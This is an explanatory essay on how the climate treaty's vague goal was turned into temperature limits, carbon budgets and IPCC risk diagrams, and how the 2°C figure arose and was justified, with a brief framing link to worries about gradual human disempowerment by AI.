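# Climate targets and integrated assessment models: turning a global goal into numbers, and whether human disempowerment could be treated the same way

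## The treaty's goal and the numbers built on it

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the treaty under which the world's governments negotiate over global warming. They adopted it in New York in May 1992 and opened it for signature a month later at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It entered into force in March 1994. By December 2006, 189 countries had ratified it, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), which assesses climate research.

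Article 2 of the treaty, as given in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, sets the "ultimate objective" of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a concentration that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where anthropogenic means caused by humans. Governments should reach that concentration within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production from being threatened and allows economic development to continue sustainably. The article does not specify a concentration, a temperature, a date or a test for distinguishing dangerous interference from tolerable interference.

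The treaty's drafters carefully avoided any single number or metric, as a critic of the later 2°C goal recalls in *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014). He or she was in the room in New York while diplomats negotiated most of the text. In *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, Oppenheimer and Petsonk trace the long-term objective largely to the Austrian delegation. Austria had hosted the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, and its diplomats thought it a mistake that neither that treaty nor the 1987 Montreal Protocol set a measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere that would constrain later bargaining over interim cuts. They got a long-term objective into the climate treaty, but it could not constrain anyone until someone gave it a value.

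The three conditions do not supply a number either. The IPCC calls the one about economic development a "double-edged sword", since both climate change and expensive emission cuts can harm development. A government can therefore cite it to support either a strict level or a lax one. The treaty does contain a figure in Article 4, where industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. But that figure came from separate negotiations about what looked politically and economically feasible, and was based little on any estimate of danger.

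### From danger to a price

Since 1992, researchers and governments have filled the gap in steps. They translate danger into a temperature limit, the limit into a total quantity of CO2, that total into an emission pathway (a schedule of emissions over the years), and the pathway into a policy or a price per tonne. Oppenheimer and Petsonk described an earlier version of these steps, which used a concentration of greenhouse gases instead of a total quantity of CO2. They judged that the uncertainty was probably greatest in the first step, from danger to a limit.

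That first step is mainly a value judgement. Research can estimate how many more people will face hunger, malaria, water shortage or coastal flooding at each level of warming. But these numbers mostly change gradually as the temperature rises, so someone has to decide where undesirable becomes dangerous. The goal also didn't have to be a temperature. The IPCC listed greenhouse gas concentration, sea level and ocean acidity as other possibilities. Oppenheimer and Petsonk saw advantages in concentration because it already had legal standing in Article 2, fluctuates less around its trend, and is a leading indicator of climate change, while temperature is a lagging one. Governments still chose temperature, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they aimed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree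 climate change target*, describe the 2°C figure as a political consensus on what policymakers of the time thought both achievable and tolerable.

Warming rises roughly in line with all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, so converting a temperature limit into a quantity of CO2 is mostly a matter of physics. The exact response of the climate is uncertain, though, so any given quantity comes with a probability of staying under the limit. *Getting it right matters*, by Rogelj, Schleussner and Hare, explains that the user must therefore choose which probability to aim for (its examples are 50 and 66 per cent) and over what time horizon. A physicist can work out the quantity of CO2 for either probability, but whether a 50 per cent chance is good enough is a judgement about how much risk to run, which can't be settled by physics.

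Spreading the total over the years is a matter of economics and engineering. The same total allows gentle cuts that start early or steep ones that start late. The White House Council on Environmental Quality noted in 1981 that the faster the world increased its use of fossil fuels, the sooner and more rapidly it would have to cut back to stay under any given ceiling. To choose a schedule, researchers use integrated assessment models (IAMs), computer models that join the economy, the energy system and the climate, and they typically look for the cheapest option. This again involves value judgements, about how much weight to give future costs against present ones and whether warming may pass the limit for a while. The glossary of the IPCC (2026) defines a "1.5°C pathway" as one with roughly a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of either staying below 1.5°C or returning to it by around 2100 after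 an overshoot, so a pathway can count as a 1.5°C pathway even if warming spends decades above that level.

Turning an emissions pathway into policy is partly an economic problem but mostly a political one. A model can be used to calculate the carbon price that would bring emissions down on schedule, but governments still have to decide whether to use a tax, a ban or a subsidy, and how much each country should cut.

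Some economists calculate the warming limit instead of choosing it beforehand. In the cost–benefit approach, which grew largely out of William Nordhaus's work at Yale, they put a money value on climate damage and look for the emissions path that best balances it against the cost of cutting emissions. The model calculates the acceptable amount of warming along with that path. Oppenheimer and Petsonk see an advantage in expressing the value judgements as explicit quantities. They also note that the method has trouble with the loss of species, which is hard to price, and with damage that falls on some regions far more than others.

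### Why CO2 accumulates

The treaty's goal is translated into a limit on total CO2 emissions because CO2 builds up in the air. Oceans, plants and soils absorb part of each year's emissions, and the rest stays in the air. The US National Research Council explained in 1979 that the oceans would take up most of the CO2 if people added it slowly enough, but that a large fraction remains in the air when emissions are rapid and growing. The concentration was then about 335 parts per million. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 425.6 in 2025, up 15.6 since 2019. One part per million corresponds to about 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2, so the air gained some 20 billion tonnes a year over that period. Human emissions were a little over 40 billion tonnes a year, so about half stayed in the air.

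Steady emissions therefore produce a rising concentration. Politicians confused the two from early on. In 1986 a group of US senators that included John Chafee asked the Environmental Protection Agency to study ways of stabilising emissions. Oppenheimer and Petsonk infer from Chafee's other statements that he actually wanted to stabilise concentrations, and they think the confusion complicated climate policy until the treaty was adopted. In its first full report, in 1990, the IPCC estimated that holding CO2 at its concentration that year would require cutting emissions by 60 per cent or more, rather than just holding them steady.

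### What 1.5°C of warming means

The IPCC defines global warming as the increase in global surface temperature relative to a baseline period, averaged over long enough, such as 20 or 30 years, to remove year-to-year swings. Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues (2026) use this definition in their study of how to tell when the world has passed 1.5°C. The common baseline is 1850–1900, the earliest period with reliable measurements across enough of the globe. It approximates the pre-industrial climate, although humans had likely already caused between zero and 0.2°C of warming by then.

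The averaging matters a good deal at present. By the figures of Forster and colleagues, 2024 was 1.51°C warmer than the baseline and 2025 was 1.39°C warmer, while the average for the decade 2016–2025 was 1.26°C. The single hot year stood 0.15°C above their estimate of human-caused warming for that year, with natural variation making up the difference. (Datasets also disagree a little: WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) has 2025 at about 1.43°C.)

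So the world has probably had a calendar year above 1.5°C without breaching the limit. Rogelj and colleagues point out that if long-term warming held steady at exactly 1.5°C, natural variation would still push half of all years above it. If governments wanted no year ever to pass 1.5°C, long-term warming would have to stop at about 1°C, and the total CO2 compatible with the limit, counting from 1870, would roughly halve. The world had already emitted more than this reduced total when they did the calculation.

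Thorne and colleagues find that the Paris Agreement does not define pre-industrial levels, global average temperature, or the measure that would show which level of warming the world has reached. Governments have since partly filled this gap by noting that they assess the goal "over a period of decades" (UNFCCC, 2022). Averaging over decades creates a delay, however, because a 20-year average centred on today needs ten years of measurements that do not exist yet. Thorne and colleagues combine several methods to avoid this delay, and estimate that long-term warming had reached 1.40°C at the end of 2024, with a range of 1.23 to 1.58°C. They estimate the human-caused part at 1.34°C.

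Scientists still dispute which of those two figures the limit refers to. In a public comment on the paper, Högner, Kain and Schleussner (2026) object to keeping both options open. They argue that the limit can only mean human-caused warming, because the 1992 treaty defines climate change as change that comes from human activity. They seem to be right about the treaty's wording. The choice makes only a modest difference, since a gap of 0.06°C equals roughly two years of warming at the current pace of about 0.27°C per decade.

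### What the IPCC may and may not do

Much of the science in the chain reaches governments through the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Under its governing principles (IPCC 1998, amended several times since), the panel assesses the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on human-induced climate change, and its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". Experts and governments review the drafts, and the panel must use its best endeavours to reach consensus. The IPCC (2010) describes its information as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

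Under this rule, the panel regards defining "dangerous" in Article 2 as beyond its legal remit. It leaves the question to governments, even though no other body has the standing to give an authoritative scientific answer.

The boundary is harder to keep in practice. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) describes these sessions as struggles between governments over what counts as policy-relevant knowledge, and the resulting statements as having a "soft" prescriptive character. Governments have also credited scientists with a choice that was their own. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, they recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, but according to the French policy institute IDDRI, scientists had never clearly and explicitly stated this.

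### Target, limit, threshold and tipping point

Discussions of climate policy often treat these four words as interchangeable. A *target* is a result that someone commits to reaching, usually by a set date. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, industrialised countries committed to bringing their average emissions for 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level.

A *limit* is a line that people choose and agree not to cross, and 2°C of warming is the standard example. In Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), Richard Betts of the UK Met Office compares it to a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on many circumstances, but a separate limit for each would be unworkable. The authorities therefore use judgement and experience to set one simple figure for everybody, and nothing special happens to a car when it passes that figure.

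A *threshold* is a level at which an effect begins. For example, the ozone hole first appeared when chlorine in the atmosphere exceeded roughly 2 parts per billion. That level was never a formal goal of the Montreal Protocol, but according to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, it guided the negotiations that led to a mandatory phase-out of the chemicals responsible.

A *tipping point* is a level beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not easily return. The West Antarctic ice sheet may have one. If warming set off its disintegration, the ice would take a very long time to rebuild, even if temperatures later fell. Oppenheimer and Petsonk cite estimates that triggering the disintegration would take between about 2°C and 10°C of warming around Antarctica. The tipping point does not depend on what governments decide, but the range of estimates is too wide to help them much in choosing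 a limit.

People regularly mistake the 1.5°C limit for a tipping point. "1.5 C is not a cliff edge," Samantha Burgess of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts told reporters in January 2026, though she added that every fraction of a degree matters. The Insurance Journal (2026) report quoting her also describes 1.5°C as the limit beyond which scientists expect severe and partly irreversible impacts, which could easily lead readers to imagine a cliff edge.

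The climate case interests people who worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation. Their goal is for humans to keep that influence. Like the treaty's goal, it is widely shared, global and too vague as stated to guide a decision.

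## What counts as dangerous climate change

Deciding what counts as "dangerous" climate change requires both a forecast, which researchers can test against measurements and models, and a value judgement about where to set the limit. Two people who agree on every forecast may therefore still disagree about what is dangerous.

The IPCC's experts ran into this division when they tried to list what makes a climate risk important. They drew up seven criteria for the 2007 report, according to *Burning Embers* (2020), a history of the panel's risk diagrams by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues. Six concerned the impacts: their size, timing, reversibility, likelihood and distribution, and how far people could adapt to them. The experts applied these six and left the seventh, the importance of what was at risk, to policymakers.

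### The five reasons for concern

The IPCC sorts climate risks into five "reasons for concern", which it introduced in 2001. Its experts had concluded that no single measure could cover harms as different as lost income, flooded homes and extinct species.

*Unique and threatened systems* are ecosystems and human communities confined to a small range, such as coral reefs, mountain glaciers and the Arctic with its Indigenous peoples. *Extreme weather events* are heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfire and coastal flooding that harm health, livelihoods, property and nature. *Distribution of impacts* refers to harm that falls disproportionately on particular groups. *Global aggregate impacts* are worldwide totals in a single unit, such as money, lives or species lost. *Large-scale singular events* are abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

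Distribution was a late addition to the 2001 list, and it partly corrects a fault in the worldwide totals. According to *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025), the 2001 report warned that a total lets gains for some cancel out losses for others, and that the weight given to each impact is necessarily subjective. But in the IPCC's 2022 chapter *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly compared countries and regions, because the research was too coarse to show inequality within them.

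### How experts draw the burning embers

The framework's diagram has one bar for each reason for concern. Height on the bar stands for global warming since 1850–1900, and the colour changes from white at the bottom through yellow and red to purple, hence the nickname "burning embers". White means scientists can't detect any impact and attribute it to climate change. Yellow, for moderate risk, means they can, with at least medium confidence. Red, for high risk, means severe and widespread impacts. Purple, which the IPCC added in 2014, means very high risk, with irreversible harm and little ability to adapt. The designers of the 2001 version took their colours from traffic lights but left out green so that nobody would read any level of warming as safe.

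The experts have to decide where on each bar one colour changes to the next. In 2001 they decided this in discussions at their meetings and kept no systematic record. For a 2019 report on land, eight experts followed a formal procedure, which Zommers and colleagues describe. They reviewed more than 300 articles, entered the evidence in a shared database and agreed on what each level of risk would mean. A risk counted as moderate, for instance, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people. No measurement could show that a million is the right number, so the experts were already making a value judgement. Each expert then privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every colour change, with reasons. The organisers pooled the answers anonymously, which made it harder for one forceful person to settle the result. They showed everyone the spread, and the experts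 could revise their figures. Finally, the experts discussed each colour change with a facilitator until they agreed.

The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* explains how experts judged the risk of losing much of the Amazon forest for the 2022 assessment, which drew on more than 110 authors from almost 40 countries. Trees there were already dying at a higher rate, the forest was absorbing less carbon, and fires were getting bigger, although land clearing was partly responsible. The experts therefore put the change from undetectable to moderate risk at about 1°C of warming. Models showed further drying and burning as the world warms, so they put high risk at about 2°C, with a range of 1.5 to 3°C, and very high risk at about 3°C. They then weighed the Amazon together with ice sheets and coral reefs to colour the whole bar for large-scale singular events.

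The edges between colours are blurred because risk grows gradually, the same global temperature can have different local effects, and future societies may be more or less vulnerable than today's. The blur is also wider when the experts want to be more certain. For extreme weather, O'Neill and colleagues placed the transition to high risk between 1.0 and 1.5°C with high confidence. They would have ended that range at 1.3°C if they had accepted medium confidence.

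Some readers took the colours for sharp thresholds anyway. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, argues that the embers helped spread the idea of a temperature beyond which there is no return, and helped make global temperature the measure of danger. The 2001 experts had chosen temperature because they could relate most studies of impacts to it. The drawback is that a bar can't show how fast the warming happens, which matters because slower warming leaves more time to adapt.

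The latest published embers are those of 2022. They assume little or no adaptation, and they give these ranges for each change of colour, in °C above 1850–1900:

| Reason for concern | To moderate risk | To high risk | To very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.4–0.7 | 0.7–1.2 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.7–1.0 | 1.5–2.0 | 2.0–3.5 |
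| Global aggregate impacts | 1.0–1.5 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.5–4.5 |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.7–1.0 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.5–4.0 |

Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025. On the 2022 scale, that puts unique systems at high risk and moving toward very high, and extreme weather most of the way to high. The other three are still at or near moderate risk, but all three start moving to high risk at 1.5°C.

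### What moved the embers

The colours have generally moved down the bars from one report to the next, so that experts now associate a given level of risk with less warming. The largest shift concerns large-scale singular events. The risk became high at about 5.5°C in the 2001 report, but below 2°C in the 2018 report. The 2022 experts kept that boundary roughly the same but lowered the transition to very high risk from above 5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C, with low confidence.

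Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, treats these revisions as the best indication that climate change looks worse the more scientists learn about it. This inference holds only if the colours moved because of new evidence, rather than a change in the method or in the experts making the judgements.

Researchers found new signs that ice sheets had lost major amounts of ice in the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that part of West Antarctica had begun an unstable retreat. That evidence has since become less clear, and O'Neill and colleagues say the retreat might still stop if the warming did. They kept the boundary low because ice-sheet models show sustained losses from West Antarctica at various levels of warming from 1.5°C upwards.

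Coral reefs are a stronger case. In 2014 the IPCC's experts expected the risk to unique systems, such as reefs, to become high at around 1.6°C of warming. By 2022 their successors judged that it had already become high at about 0.9°C. A marine heatwave in 2015 and 2016 had killed half the coral on shallow reefs across the northern and central Great Barrier Reef. Observation had shown that the earlier estimate was too optimistic.

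Changes in method had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. The 2001 experts worked in broad bands of whole degrees, so small differences from their figures mean little. In 2014 the IPCC began to count a risk as moderate only if scientists could attribute an impact to climate change, which probably helped move the colours for extreme weather slightly up the bar. Marbaix and colleagues calculate that revised estimates of past warming would shift the 2014 figures by only 0.08°C, whereas several boundaries moved by roughly 1°C between 2014 and 2022. The IPCC describes its 2022 methods as identical to those of 2014, apart from a more structured procedure.

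The influence of the judges is harder to rule out. Only two of the nineteen experts who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had also worked on the 2001 one. Between those two reports, the average boundary between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C to 1.5°C. This was one of the largest revisions, and the IPCC had no formal procedure for such judgements at the time. Zommers and colleagues think that better science and a broader literature explain most of the changes, though they say a full explanation would need a separate study. Several of them helped to produce the embers, so they have a stake in the answer. Still, if the judges had become more alarmed in general, the thresholds in every bar should have fallen, but those for unique systems and for distribution stayed fairly stable up to 2018.

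### Why harm can rise faster than temperature

Many physical changes are proportional to the rise in global temperature. The hottest days, for example, get hotter roughly in line with the average, but the number of very hot days grows much faster. Knutti and colleagues report that days above a fixed temperature threshold become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than twenty times as common with 2°C.

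The reason is the shape of the temperature distribution. Suppose temperatures in some place follow a bell curve, and one day in 1,000 is hotter than a certain threshold. If warming shifts the whole curve by a little under 0.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), six days in 1,000 exceed the threshold. A second shift of the same size raises the count to about 27, adding about 21 days where the first added five, because it pushes a thicker part of the curve past the threshold.

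Rarer heat extremes follow a similar pattern. O'Neill and colleagues consider extremes that would occur over land once in 50 years without human influence. At 2°C of warming, these become 13.9 times as likely, occurring roughly every three or four years. At 4°C, they become 39.2 times as likely, occurring in nearly four years out of five.

Harm can rise even more steeply, because bodies, crops and ecosystems cope with heat up to a point and then fail. In one study of 34,000 insect species, 6 per cent lost more than half of their climatically suitable range at 1.5°C, and 18 per cent did at 2°C. According to Knutti and colleagues, the risk is much higher at 4°C than at 2°C, but adaptation could not remove much more of it.

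Some risks rise less steeply. Downpours that used to come once in ten years become 1.7 times as likely at 2°C and 2.7 times as likely at 4°C, so their frequency rises almost linearly. Marbaix and colleagues collected all the embers that the IPCC published from 2001 to 2022, including those for particular regions and sectors, and scored the levels of risk from 0 to 3. In the latest set, excluding cases with high adaptation, the median risk rises from moderate at 1.5°C to high somewhere between 2 and 2.3°C. They acknowledge that the scoring is partly arbitrary, and the IPCC has published no regional embers for Asia or South America, but the result agrees with the five main bars. It is a reason to stop warming early, but even a steep rise in risk doesn't show at what temperature harm stops being tolerable.

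### Why science alone cannot set the level

Knutti and colleagues also point out that choosing a limit would be difficult even with exact forecasts, because people don't face equal risks. They ask whether governments that choose a level of warming that is tolerable on average are "accepting that half will live dangerously". If the goal is instead to avoid all the risks, the world has probably passed the safe level already.

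O'Neill and colleagues conclude that climate change becomes dangerous at many different temperatures, depending on who or what is at risk. They find that the risk to crops becomes high at about 1.5 to 2°C of warming in Africa and at about 2.8°C in Europe. Between 1.5 and 2°C, the number of people exposed to several climate risks at once roughly doubles, and Asian and African regions account for 85 to 95 per cent of that exposure.

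Avoiding every risk is no longer possible. Scientists have attributed the first extinctions to climate change, including that of the Bramble Cay melomys, a small Australian rodent. Low-lying communities in the tropics and near the poles already suffer severe impacts. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, reports that a UN assessment published that September projects warming to peak at around 1.8°C in the best case and to reach roughly 2.6°C under current policies. On the 2022 embers diagram, at 1.8°C the risk to unique systems would be most of the way to very high, and the risk from extreme weather would be starting to rise to that level.

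Any level of warming governments choose leaves some people and places in danger, so choosing one means deciding whose losses to accept. A climate model can't settle that, and neither can adding up the losses in money, because someone has to decide how much each loss counts.

Science can still narrow the choice a great deal. Knutti and colleagues themselves say scientists should spell out what each proposed limit would mean, including what adaptation could prevent and at what cost. The embers show some of this. At 1.5°C, three of the five bars are still at moderate risk. At 2.5°C, unique systems are at very high risk, and the other four bars have reached or passed the start of the transition to that level. At 4°C, all but global aggregate impacts have completed the transition. Whatever else people value, those who think mass hunger and extinction are bad have little reason to call 4°C safe.

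That leaves a range of perhaps a degree or two within which informed people can reasonably disagree. Some scientists regard even 2°C, the limit governments first agreed on, as "utterly inadequate", and others have argued that a cautious person could hardly accept much more than 1°C.

### Danger as people experience it

The embers record experts' judgement about the world as a whole. In 2004 Suraje Dessai and colleagues called definitions of this kind "external" and contrasted them with "internal" ones, in which danger is the insecurity people themselves experience or perceive. They argued that climate policy has to consider both.

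The same physical change threatens some people far more than others. O'Neill and colleagues find that whether people reach the limits of what they can currently adapt to depends mostly on money, institutions and policy. Half a metre of sea-level rise may be a nuisance to a town that can afford a sea wall but force a town without one to move. Some losses, such as a burial ground or a way of life that depends on sea ice, also matter enormously to those who suffer them but barely affect a global total.

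Experience is not a sufficient guide either. Nobody can feel an ice sheet pass the point at which it commits later generations to higher seas, and people may feel safe because the harm has not reached them yet. Experts are better placed to warn of such dangers, but not to judge how much a reef or a village matters, which the IPCC declined to do in 2007. People who live in or near such places know things about their value that a survey of the literature is unlikely to contain.

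## How two degrees became the limit, and what justifies it

Governments eventually chose 2°C, which is within the range where informed people can disagree. An economist suggested the number as a rough guess in the 1970s, before the climate treaty existed. Over the next forty years, scientists and politicians kept the number but changed the reasons for it.

### An economist's rough guess

In 1975 William Nordhaus wanted to estimate the lowest cost of keeping CO2 below a ceiling, but he knew of no earlier attempt to suggest what that ceiling should be. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* he argued that the effects of CO2 should stay well within the normal range of long-term climate variation. The climate had varied by about 5°C in the distant past, and the 1970s were already near the warm end of that range. Further warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the world outside the range of the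 last several hundred thousand years.

Nordhaus set his ceiling at a doubling of CO2, not at 2°C. According to studies of the time, a doubling would warm the world by between 0.6 and 2.4°C. He also tested a stricter and a looser ceiling. Part of his reasoning was that people could correct a mistake. The concentration would fall once they stopped burning fossil fuels, and they could take CO2 out of the air if the damage turned out worse than expected. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and the standards themselves "rough guesses". He wasn't even certain that he had the direction of the desired change in CO2 right.

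He repeated the argument in 1977 and added a chart, which Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three Views of Two Degrees*, regard as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit. The chart compared projected warming with the estimated maximum temperature of the last 100,000 years. It measured temperature from the 1850–1884 average, while the text still used the temperature of the 1970s, so the baseline was inconsistent from the start.

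An ice core from Vostok in Antarctica later supported his claim about the past, indicating that the world had hardly ever been much more than 2°C warmer than around 1800. But staying within the natural range is a weak guarantee of safety. Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the range includes an ice-covered Europe, changes in sea level of more than 100 metres, and swings of up to 16°C over Greenland within decades. Knutti and colleagues add that the past is a better guide for natural systems than for human ones. People have far better technology for reducing risks than they did even a century ago, but the planet also has to support more than seven billion of them.

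Nordhaus had based his argument for 2°C on what the climate used to be like. In 1990 an advisory group set up by two UN agencies and an international council of scientists gave a different reason for the same number. The group warned, in a report that Jaeger and Jaeger quote, that above 2°C the danger of serious harm to ecosystems and of "non-linear responses" would grow quickly.

### The German council's sum

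The best-known derivation of 2°C comes from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU in German), a group of natural and social scientists. It advised the German government before the climate treaty's first conference, in Berlin in spring 1995. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) starts from two principles, the "preservation of Creation" and the avoidance of unreasonable costs.

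The temperature limit comes from the first principle. The council reasoned that today's ecosystems took shape within the temperature range of the recent ice ages and the warm periods between them. The warmest global average in that range was 16.1°C, in the last warm period before the present one. The council added a margin of 0.5°C, which gave a ceiling of 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, so the world could warm by another 1.3°C. Jaeger and Jaeger add the 0.7°C of warming that had already happened and arrive at 2.0°C above pre-industrial levels. *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, by Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues (1999), uses a pre-industrial average of 14.6°C, which gives the same result.

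The result depends directly on the margin:

| Margin | Ceiling | Further warming allowed after 1995 | Total warming since pre-industrial times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1°C | 0.8°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 16.6°C | 1.3°C | 2.0°C |
| 1.0°C | 17.1°C | 1.8°C | 2.5°C |

In 1995 the council added half a degree at both the warm and the cold end of the range, explaining that it wanted to draw the range as generously as possible. *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century*, by council members Graßl, Kokott and colleagues (2003), gave another reason, that the margin accounted for an improved capacity to adapt. Neither reason derives the half degree from a measurement, and either would support a quarter of a degree or a full degree just as well.

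By then the council also had a lower estimate of past warming, 0.6°C instead of 0.7°C. With that figure, the 1995 sum would have given a limit of 1.9°C. The council kept the limit at 2°C and raised the remaining allowance to 1.4°C. It seems that the council now treated 2°C as fixed and adjusted the other numbers to fit it.

### Working backwards from tolerable outcomes

The sum was one step in a larger method. Most researchers at the time assumed some growth in population and the economy, derived emissions from it, and calculated the warming. The council worked backwards and called this an "inverse" scenario. It first decided what burden nature and society could tolerate. It then worked out which changes in climate would keep the burden within that limit, which concentrations of CO2 would prevent larger changes, and which emission schedules would lead to those concentrations. Governments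 could then divide the permitted emissions between countries and choose their policies.

This method gives a set of permitted schedules, and governments can choose among them on other grounds. Petschel-Held and colleagues treat each limit as a knock-out criterion, which rules out any policy that breaks it, however well the policy does otherwise. They contrast this with cost–benefit analysis, which allows a large enough gain in one place to make up for any loss in another. In their view, governments usually settle environmental problems by agreeing on limits, as they did for the ozone layer, without comparing costs and benefits in detail.

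The council derived two more limits from its second principle, on costs. Climate damage should not exceed 5 per cent of the world's yearly output, and the world should not warm by more than 0.2°C per decade. The council chose 5 per cent because economists thought damage of 3 to 5 per cent, lasting for decades, would seriously disrupt society. For comparison, it noted that West Germany was transferring about 5 per cent of national output to the former East each year.

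The link between the two limits is the weakest part of the scheme. Most studies put the damage from a doubling of CO2 at 1 to 2 per cent of world output, and in the council's models such a doubling meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade. Because these studies left out droughts, floods, storms and interactions with other environmental problems, the council judged that the true cost at that rate could be as high as 5 per cent. In an appendix it described its assumptions about damage as an "educated guess". Its separate ecological argument was hardly firmer. Ecosystems would probably struggle to adapt to more than 0.1°C per decade, and the council simply assumed that they could stand twice as much. Graßl and colleagues later kept the rate limit as a precaution, but acknowledged that it was less well supported than the limit on total warming.

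The council also assumed that the world would find it harder to adapt as it approached the ceiling. In its formula, damage rises with the square of the rate of warming, so warming twice as fast does four times the damage. Within the last degree below the ceiling, the formula also divides the damage by the distance that remains. With half a degree left, the same rate of warming therefore does twice as much damage. To keep the damage at 5 per cent, the rate has to fall as the temperature rises:

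permitted rate = 0.2°C per decade × √(ceiling − current temperature)

For instance, when the temperature is a quarter of a degree below the ceiling, the world is allowed to warm by only 0.1°C per decade, and at the ceiling it is not allowed to warm at all. On a graph of temperature against rate of warming, the permitted area is a window with a curved corner.

The council then used a simple model of the climate and the carbon cycle to find emission schedules that stay inside this window. It found that people could emit just under 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon in total, and would have to cut emissions almost to zero over several centuries. If emissions kept growing as before, the world would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years and then have to cut them by about 40 per cent within a few years. Or it could start cutting emissions after about five years, by just under 1 per cent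 a year. Over two centuries the two schedules allow almost the same total, 820 and 802 billion tonnes of carbon, so the council recommended the gradual one. It regarded these cuts as a minimum, partly because it had left out methane and the other greenhouse gases.

### From Berlin to Paris

Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired the Berlin conference. Jaeger and Jaeger credit the council, and especially Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who later chaired it, with convincing her of the 2°C limit. In 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union declared that global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

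The limit on the rate of warming was gradually dropped. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the Right Climate Target Was Agreed in Paris*, recall that discussions with scientists and interested parties reduced the curved window to a straight line at 2°C. They don't think this did much harm, because a limit on total warming also limits the rate. But it limits the rate only loosely. In 2025, human-caused warming was about 1.37°C and rising by about 0.27°C per decade, while the council's formula allows about 0.16°C per decade at that temperature. Warming was therefore already outside the council's window, though still below 2°C.

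In 2003 the council also tried to support the limit by estimating the harm at each level of warming. Graßl and colleagues judged that climate change would be dangerous if it shifted more than 20 to 30 per cent of the area of any large type of ecosystem. They estimated that up to 15 to 20 per cent of the world's ecosystem area would shift at 1 to 2°C of warming, and probably more than 20 per cent beyond 2°C. Serious problems for food production also seemed to begin at around 2°C, but they could find no threshold for human health. They acknowledged that science could not yet derive such limits rigorously. They also chose the 20 to 30 per cent threshold themselves, after the council had defended 2°C for years, which weakens the agreement between the two methods as evidence for the limit.

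World leaders took up the two-degree figure in 2009, first at a summit of the G8 group of large economies and then in the Copenhagen Accord. The accord had no legal force because the conference only took note of it. The treaty's members first agreed on the limit a year later in Cancún, with an option to tighten it to 1.5°C after a scientific review. In 2015, 195 countries adopted the Paris Agreement, with its double goal.

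By then, politicians had been citing 2°C as a scientific finding for years, while most scientists regarded it as a political choice, so each group could leave it to the other to justify the number.

### Catastrophe, optimum or focal point

Jaeger and Jaeger examine three justifications for 2°C. People have treated it as the threshold for catastrophe, as the best balance of costs and benefits, and as a focal point, a number many parties can coordinate on because each expects the others to use it.

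If 2°C were the edge of a catastrophe, some large part of the climate system should change abruptly near that temperature. Jaeger and Jaeger consider the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Simulations available in 2010 suggested that the currents would continue if warming stayed below 2.5°C, and experts' estimates of the chance of a breakdown this century ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. One study found that a breakdown would do only modest economic damage in Europe, but it did not analyse the possible effects on weather in the southern hemisphere.

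The evidence on ocean currents suggested a limit above 2°C, but the evidence on sea level suggested one far below it. The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues argued from records of the distant past that CO2 should fall from 385 parts per million to 350 or less. On their evidence, 2°C of warming may raise the sea by more than 30 metres over the coming millennia. Jaeger and Jaeger reply that this argument, if accepted in full, would require a return to the pre-industrial 280. Knutti and colleagues likewise found clear thresholds in some local systems but little evidence of a single one for the whole planet. They add that if there is one, nobody yet knows at what temperature.

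In 2005 the European Commission made an economic argument for the 2°C limit, claiming that its benefits outweigh its costs. That may well be true, but it is also true of many other limits. The best limit is the one at which tightening it a little more would cost exactly as much as it saves. Jaeger and Jaeger apply this test to the Commission's own figures. Moving from 2.5 to 2°C would save about 0.5 per cent of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 per cent. On these figures the world should tighten the limit further, to 1°C or even 0.5°C. But if one gives future damage less weight because it is far off, as Nordhaus did in his later models, the best limit can be above 2°C.

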